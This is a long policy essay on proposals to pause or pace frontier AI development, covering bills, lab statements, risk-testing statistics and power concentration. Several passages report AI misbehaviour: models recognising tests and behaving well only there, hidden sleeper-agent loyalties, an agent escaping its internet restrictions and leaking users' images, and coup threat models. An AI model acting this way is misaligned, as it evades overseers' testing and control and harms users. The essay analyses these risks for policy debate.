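Supporters of a pause think governments have had enough warning. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to halt advanced AI development in the United States, they cited the break-in at Hugging Face. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon with no idea where the edge is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he repeats his advice to the driver: "You need to stop the car!"

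Others who talk about pausing want something much milder. At least four demands have similar names, but they differ in what they would stop and what would have to happen before work could resume.

### Four demands

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also thought developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident the risks were manageable,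 but they did not make this a condition for ending the pause.

The same institute published a much shorter statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which they described as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably and strong public support for building it. Until then, developers could continue to improve AI that falls short of superintelligence.

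*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, would combine a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to their summary, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. The term would cover any system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

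The temporary pause would apply to all "advanced AI development" and last until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator, a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers, would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

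The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines *pacing* as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. Amodei gives a similar definition in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Unlike a pause, pacing would let companies keep training models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

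| Demand | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Advanced AI development | A working regulator with rules and model reviews |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Nothing, since it is permanent |
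| Pacing | Nothing outright | No fixed condition, since the pace can change |

Only the 2025 statement makes agreement about safety a condition for resuming work. The length of the Sanders–Casar pause depends on how quickly government acts. It could end within months without any progress in alignment, or last for years despite successful research if government were deadlocked. Once the pause ended, much would depend on how strict the regulator's reviews were.

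The bill also sets a much lower bar for superintelligence than the 2025 statement does. A system would only have to match people across a broad range of tasks, which some frontier models arguably do already, so the permanent ban might cover products that millions of people use. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office instead describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", can overthrow governments or have dangerous abilities such as subverting commands to shut down. Whether the ban covered existing models would therefore depend on the final wording.

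### What could show that AI is safe

A developer might present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer might argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards would prevent the model from using that ability to do harm. Arguments based on lack of ability become harder to make as models improve. OpenAI could no longer argue that GPT-6 Astra lacked dangerous hacking ability once the model had reached the company's Critical level. A safety case for selling monitored access to a model would not cover publishing its weights or letting it do AI research.

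A regulator could instead set a risk threshold, such as a limit on how often a model may take a catastrophic action. Very low limits are hard to verify by testing. Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that they see no failures is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need about 3/*p* tests without a failure. That is 3,000 tests for a limit of one in a thousand and three million for one in a million. Anthropic searched 141,006 hacking tests after the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if none of them had shown a failure, they could have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 47,000.

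Tests that measure overall risk have the same problem. In the safety-testing model Bostrom uses, a system whose risk stays fixed must pass about twenty tests in a row before the results favour a 10% risk over a 20% risk by ten to one.

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. But some models can recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did. Suppose a model would misbehave in a fraction *b* of real cases, but recognises a fraction *a* of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will then see it misbehave at a rate of only:

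*b* × (1 − *a*)

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test but would misbehave in 1% of real cases, testers will see one failure in 10,000 tests when it recognises 99% of them. If it recognises every test, they will see no failures, however many tests they run. A trustworthy model may also recognise tests, so recognition alone is not evidence of deception, but it means that a clean record could come from either a trustworthy model or a deceptive one.

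One way around this is to look inside the model and alter it, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can also monitor real use, but by then people are already exposed to the risk. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that testers can check whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet check "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

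Requiring scientific consensus would let experts weigh all this evidence together, but they are far from agreeing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the dispute as one between people who think AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation and people who think the chance is above 90%. Someone would also have to decide how much dissent a consensus allows and who counts as an expert, when many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that want to sell them.

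The condition of public support concerns whether people have agreed to accept a risk that a few companies would otherwise impose on them. It is separate from safety, because a majority can vote for something dangerous. The 2025 statement does not specify whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature would be enough. It also does not specify which public must agree, though a catastrophe could affect people in countries that had no say.

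Who judges safety matters as much as the standard they apply. A developer has the best information about its model and the strongest financial reason to approve it. Outside evaluators have less reason to be lenient, but they depend on the developer for access to the model. Sanders and Casar would give the job to a federal agency, whose decision would have legal force. But the agency would need to hire people who understand the models, and it would answer to politicians who might want to see a popular product released or to beat a rival country.

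### The burden of proof

Supporters of a pause say that people who want to expose everyone to a serious risk should first show that the risk is acceptable. The people at risk have not agreed to it, and the harm may be irreversible. Developers also know more about their systems than anyone else and would make most of the money. On this view, developers should not build a system if nobody can tell whether it is safe, even without proof that it is dangerous.

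Soares compares AI to a bridge. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would expect those who wanted it closed to prove it would fall.

One objection is that no technology could meet this standard in advance. Nobody in 1903 could have shown that air travel would be safe, and engineers made it safe partly by studying crashes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that people can never reduce a risk to zero, though he thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small.

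Much of the evidence may also come only from building the systems. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system. If so, a ban on building could prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it.

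The comparison with aircraft has an important weakness, though. An early crash killed a few people, and others could learn from it. Supporters of a ban fear that the first serious accident with superintelligence might kill everyone. Safe trial and error therefore depends on small failures coming before large ones and resembling them closely enough for developers to learn how to prevent the large ones.

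A standard also doesn't have to require certainty about everything a technology might do. Companies test new drugs on a few volunteers before giving them to thousands of patients, and at each stage they need only enough evidence to justify the next. A regulator could treat AI the same way. This would answer much of the objection for systems only slightly more capable than existing ones. It would work less well if one training run could produce a sudden jump in ability, because the early stages would then reveal little about the later ones.

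Some supporters of a pause accept that it would be very long. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

### What delay costs

If superintelligence would save lives, waiting for evidence that it is safe would lead to deaths it could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that the present is therefore not a safe baseline for judging AI. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation.

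His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without it. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases expected lifespan when:

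(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. But the limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Most supporters of a pause want to wait, not to give up superintelligence forever, so Bostrom's calculations about timing are more relevant. In these, people face a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch. Safety research meanwhile removes a fixed share of the remaining risk from AI each year. It makes sense to wait as long as the research reduces the risk by more than people lose through ordinary deaths. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

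(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*λ* + *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *λ* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *λ* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to 18.6%. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best time is when the risk has fallen to 3.4%.

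The table shows some of the waiting times Bostrom calculates. The last column uses a 3% discount rate, so each year of life counts for about 3% less than the year before.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 50%, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
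| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

A short wait is enough if safety research is fast, but if it is slow, waiting achieves little while people die. Discounting future years can change the answer from launching at once to waiting 29 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for less than the decades people already expect to have.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause there for a few months or years. This plan is almost the opposite of the 2025 statement, which would prevent anyone from building such a system. It also requires developers to keep the system under control during the pause, and developers failed to control their systems in several tests in 2026.

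All these results count only people alive now. Bostrom has said he would not argue that this is the correct moral view, only that it may form part of one. Häggström rejected the paper in *Full speed ahead*, calling its support for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances.

The economist Charles Jones reaches more cautious results by concentrating on income. In the model from Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed risk of human extinction. Society has to decide how many years to run it. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Call this ratio *v*, the growth rate *g* and the yearly risk *δ*. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as:

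*v* < *g*/*δ*

At a risk of 1% a year, *g*/*δ* is 10, so it makes sense to start. As people become richer, they have more to lose and *v* rises. If every doubling of income makes people better off by the same amount, *v* reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people consume 55 times as much as before, and society has accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk of 2% a year, *g*/*δ* is only 5, which is less than *v*'s starting value of 6, so society should never start.

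Jones says that he made up the two risk figures, so neither result is a forecast. The result also changes if extra income matters much less to people who are already rich. Under a standard version of that assumption, with a yearly risk of 1%, society should run the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a 4% chance of extinction. Even infinite wealth would not justify a large risk, because there is a limit to how much it could improve anyone's life.

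Jones finds one major exception. If AI greatly reduces deaths from other causes, large extinction risks can become acceptable, because the benefit and the harm are both measured in lives. Most of the difference between the two papers arises because Bostrom assumes an enormous extension of life, while Jones's simplest model includes none. So anyone who opposes a pause because of the harm from delay needs to show that superintelligence would soon deliver life-extending medicine, and that other AI could not deliver much of it first. Bostrom himself says that if medical progress were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

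Jones's simplest model also leaves out the possibility of using a pause to make AI safer. Tom Houlden added it in an extension, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024). After he corrected an error in his code, he found that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

By the summer of 2026, many people at the leading firms wanted at least the ability to slow down. "Pacing the Frontier", the employee statement of 28 July, eventually had more than 1,300 signatories. The employees warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

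The signatories wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore wanted the government to help develop technical and political tools for slowing down together, but they were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

This careful wording helped people with very different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. The statement is good evidence of worry among senior researchers, since the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta,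 but it is weaker evidence about the workforce as a whole.

Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years, and thought its ambiguity was worth accepting to get so many signatures. Soares thought it played down the danger. He objected to the phrase "may need" and argued that stronger security would be useless against a superintelligence that could improve itself.

### Amodei's two essays

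In September, Amodei went further and wrote that developers must improve AI more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was *recursive self-improvement*, a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He said this had begun across the industry and had made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

His other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but similarly misaligned group of AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could now learn so much from existing models.

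He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, as banks sometimes do for government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law might prevent such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

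OpenAI's leaders made similar statements. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown on the same day that the company said its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). About a week later, Altman supported pacing AI development and said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

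On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which proposed a federal law based on five principles:

1. *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
2. *Testing and auditing.* People outside the company would check its models and safety work.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of employees.
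4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend the period.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* Companies would have to allow enough time for safety work to keep up with capabilities.

He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with the federal law alone to shield companies from liability for harm. He still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian countries must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

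Anthropic also announced that it had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted time to secure its weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress is too slow.

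According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and more than 100 of its technical employees are moving to safety and security work.

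A six-week delay is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, whose rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. If its closest rival were three months behind, the delay would halve its lead. But only Anthropic decides whether the delay has achieved enough, and no law prevents it from ending the delay early.

If each new model needs help from the one before it, a 14-day waiting period limits a company to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day period would limit it to four. The voluntary rule would make little difference at the present pace, but it would begin to matter if self-improvement shortened each cycle to a few weeks. Even then, Anthropic's staff and older models could continue research during the wait.

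### OpenAI's proposal

Altman and Brockman responded within hours in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that developers should continue to build smarter AI, but with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

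They suggested *perplexity* as a shared measure of capability. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *N* words or pieces of words that actually appear, its perplexity is:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model has a lower score, and a perfect one would score 1.

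Perplexity is easy to measure, but it would be a poor legal limit on its own. Pachocki admits that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not fully capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) summarised a TechCrunch report. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its system more capable in other ways. OpenAI also calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them.

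Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that ignored it, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They said only that the first limit should reflect people's continuing ability to monitor the models. The education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). That is a little harsh, since having to show safeguards before each step would be a real constraint if somebody independent judged them, but the proposal as written would allow OpenAI to judge its own safeguards.

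OpenAI also disclosed that in September it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after several safety incidents. In one incident, an AI agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images.

Earlier that month, Sanders's office had pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause under certain conditions, and said none had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. Events that autumn make that criticism less accurate for OpenAI and Anthropic. But each company still chose when to slow down and for how long, and neither had to show anyone else that it was safe to continue.

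### How much slowing is enough

Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is far too small. He supposes that AI would pass beyond Anthropic's control six Claude generations after self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then delay the catastrophe he expects by only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car in fog from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and now thinks 85 would have been a better figure than 50. He wants companies to stop even if their rivals don't.

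His calculation leaves out the six-week delay, but it gives a sense of scale. Over the same six generations, the 60- to 90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, about the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The voluntary wait would add less than a quarter of a year. By Amodei's reasoning, then, most of the benefit depends on a law that does not yet exist. Häggström objects that Anthropic should adopt the longer wait now, without guarantees from its competitors.

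Mowshowitz is more sympathetic, but he also thinks Anthropic's safety standards are too low. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful management will be enough for superintelligence. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will start a "race to the top" in safety, but Mowshowitz says the company also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad bargain if even the best safety practices are "woefully inadequate". In July he had favoured requiring any laboratory that failed safety requirements to pause frontier training until it could pass.

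Opponents of any slowdown argue that it would cost lives and might achieve little. Some also say that it would protect the largest firms or let China catch up. Bostrom adds that stopping just short of superintelligence may make the world more dangerous, because slightly weaker systems could help people make biological weapons or destabilise governments without yet providing the medicine that would justify the risk. A pause at that point would prolong the danger. His concern is a good reason to choose the stopping point carefully, but it would also support stopping earlier.

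The argument that people would die waiting for AI's benefits is much stronger against a pause of decades than against one of weeks. In Bostrom's timing model, people face a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so a six-week delay gives them about a 0.3% chance of dying before the benefits arrive. Even someone who counts only people alive now should accept that delay if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.3 percentage points. A 14-day delay would need to reduce it by about 0.1 points. An opponent who uses this argument against even these short delays would have to believe that they would reduce the risk by less than these amounts, or that slowing down would cause some other harm.

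## Who holds power under each option

Opponents of a slowdown say it would protect whichever firms are ahead when it starts. Critics of safety testing make a similar complaint about testing rules, and some supporters of a pause say the race itself favors the leading firms. All of them fear that a few people will gain power nobody else can check, but they disagree about which option would lead to that.

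### How AI could concentrate power

A firm can gain power by controlling something other businesses need. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, describe how application developers pay for access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and build their products on them. The three firms also build, buy and invest in applications, so they compete with their own customers. They could charge a rival more or give it slower service, which Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to forbid.

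A customer who is treated badly can switch to another model, but political power may be much harder to take back. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. The danger would come from AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning.

Even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, go on strike or warn the public. A leader would no longer need these people if AI systems did their work and obeyed only the leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first.

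AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. A chief executive who had replaced most employees with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden personal loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to their successors. An army could then buy robots run by these models that pass its security tests but later turn on the government. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

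Forethought also worries about exclusive access to advanced AI. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. If only a few executives or officials could use them, that group could put more work into weapons and hacking than the whole world does today. It might be able to seize power without defeating an entire army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

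All this depends on AI far more capable than today's. Forethought shows that such a coup is possible, but not how likely it is. Solving alignment would not remove the danger. People are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that obviously disobeys them, so better methods of control could make AI more useful to someone planning a coup, unless it also refused illegal orders.

Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and adopt security that even senior executives cannot bypass. It also wants them to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Such sharing conflicts with keeping future frontier models for internal use, which would give the firms' leaders the exclusive access that worries Forethought.

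### What the market figures measure

How concentrated the market looks depends on what one counts. Ramzanali and Wheeler name three dominant model builders. Closed models held the top four places on the capability index Mozilla used, but eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights.

The index ranks models by ability, regardless of how many people use them. OpenRouter measures usage by the amount of text, so a cheap model doing long, simple jobs counts for more than an expensive one doing short, difficult jobs. It also leaves out customers who buy directly from a developer. None of these figures measures revenue or shows who could afford to train the next frontier model.

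Economists often summarise market shares as an effective number of firms. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the firms' shares, the effective number is:

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

Suppose three firms have 40%, 30% and 20% of a market, and ten others have 1% each. There are thirteen firms, but the effective number of firms is only 3.4. The same calculation for chips or cloud computing may give very different results.

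*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the AI industry would probably become less competitive because the supply chain and the cost of development favour established companies. The success of Chinese open-weight models is evidence against this prediction in the market for models, but much weaker evidence against it in the market for the computing power needed to train them.

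### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they regulate. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking it. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), he and other critics argue that safety rules could entrench the largest firms by making it harder for competitors to release models. Fortune (2026) reported his stronger claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow.

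Anthropic's refusal to sign the July open-weights letter added to the suspicion. The investor Bill Gurley said open weights compete with the company's economic strategy, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Heath also found "overwhelming concern" about the frontier firms' power at a meeting of AI researchers, executives and academics in San Francisco, as he wrote in *The AI frontier is closing* (2026).

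Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that barring Americans from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. He wants tests for closed models as well as open ones. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) points out that he does want controls on chips and distillation, which help determine how powerful open models can become. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both controls. The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, The Next Web reports.

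A safety rule can protect large firms from competition even if nobody intends it to. Suppose safety testing costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Exempting less capable models, as Amodei suggests, would spare most small developers this cost. It would not help a company that wants to publish the weights of a model close to the frontier, which may be unable to pass a strict test.

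Amodei's proposals would also restrict Anthropic, which would have to let outside evaluators work inside the company and wait before using a new model for AI research. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to propose such limits on itself. OpenAI's reported lobbying against mandatory outside audits is harder to defend on these grounds.

### The order of 12 June 2026

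If a few firms control the strongest models, a government can control those models by controlling the firms. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

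The two sides disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the order by raising concerns.

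Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. As Anthropic understood it, the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company had seen the technique reveal a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could find without the technique.

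The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on its export-control power, which it had applied to chips but never to access to an AI model. When someone abroad uses a closed model, its weights stay on the developer's servers, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. An essay published by Harvard Law Review raised similar doubts.

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed selected "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, all of them American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access, but lost it days after Anthropic offered it. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable was back on public sale by the next day. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the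 government's request.

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that asked companies to voluntarily submit models for testing. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, points out that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, and argues that the Commerce directive imposed it anyway. The progressive Center for American Progress also thinks the voluntary system has become a form of licensing.

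The order shows that a government can quickly stop public use of a closed model, an advantage of concentrated development. It also shows that officials can easily use that power without clear standards. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The order controlled only who used the models, and Chatham House notes that restricting a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one.

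Control over release dates also gives officials financial power over the firms. Dean Ball, another former White House adviser, argues that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). A government that can delay a release by weeks can therefore pressure a firm on other matters.

In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. Just Security reported speculation that this dispute explained why Commerce had singled out Anthropic in June, but nobody has proved a connection.

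On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Forethought wants government contracts to include terms against helping with coups. The directive may rule out such terms and so remove a useful check on the state.

### What open weights disperse

The June order gave makers of open-weight models a selling point. The day after Anthropic withdrew Fable, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and cited the order as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, The Next Web reports. Z.ai's shares rose 33%. Open-weight models do benefit customers, since no developer can take away a model they have downloaded, raise its price or read what they ask it.

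But they are independent only in using the model they already hold. To build a better one, they would need chips, data and a large training budget. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic partnered with cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon because they needed these resources. West (2026) told a US Senate committee that the largest technology companies had for years paid for most AI infrastructure to keep their dominance of cloud computing.

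Many users of large open models also have to rent the computers that run them. Suppose all thirteen firms in the earlier example switched to free models but rented their computers from two equally large cloud companies. They would no longer depend on a model developer, but the effective number of suppliers that could cut them off would be two.

This helps explain why some companies signed the July letter. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, so all three can earn more when free models increase demand for computing power. Google and OpenAI signed too, although both still depend on selling access to closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted. Critics can therefore say the signatories want openness mainly in the parts of the industry where they don't make their money.

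Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the letter and the employees' call for pacing point to the same two-tier future, in which customisable models spread throughout the economy while a few companies keep the most advanced ones and help write the rules for them. This is a good criticism of the claim that open weights disperse power over the whole industry, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that customers are freer with a downloaded model than with a rented one.

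Open models might also make a coup harder, because opponents would have capable AI of their own. How much this helps depends on the speed of progress. Suppose open models are four months behind and some measure of useful ability doubles every *d* months. The leader's advantage is then:

2^(4/*d*)

If AI ability doubles once a year, the leader is only 1.26 times as capable as a rival four months behind. If AI automates its own research and ability doubles every month, the same gap makes the leader 16 times as capable.

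Open weights also make it easier for a government to get an AI workforce that obeys it. A developer can refuse to let a government use its closed model for surveillance, as Anthropic did, but it cannot enforce that refusal once the weights are public, because the government can run its own copy and train it not to refuse. Open release therefore protects citizens better from AI firms than from their own government.

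### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

Critics say a slowdown could consolidate the power of the frontier companies just as many others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). The leaders would keep their models, customers and data centres. A newcomer that needed a better model to win those customers would not be allowed to build one.

How far this is true depends on what the pause would stop. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have stopped only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so weaker competitors could have continued until they reached that level. If a pause set a similar limit at today's frontier, a developer four months behind would need about four months to catch up at its present pace. The leaders would then lose the advantage that, as Ball describes, lets them recover their training costs.

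The pause proposed by Sanders and Casar would apply to all "advanced AI development". Depending on how the law defined that phrase, it could stop trailing firms as well as leading ones, preserving the leaders' advantage. The leaders could also spend their income during the pause on chips and researchers, and resume development with a larger lead. A cap on capability would protect the leaders less than a general halt, because other firms could keep developing until they reached it, but it would require a reliable way to measure capability.

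Supporters of a pause can also reply more broadly that the race may concentrate power much more than a freeze would. Forethought expects that once AI is better than people at AI research, the leading project could gain a huge advantage over its rivals. A pause before that point would preserve the leaders' advantage but stop it from growing. The routes to a coup that Forethought describes all require AI far more capable than today's, so an effective pause would delay them all.

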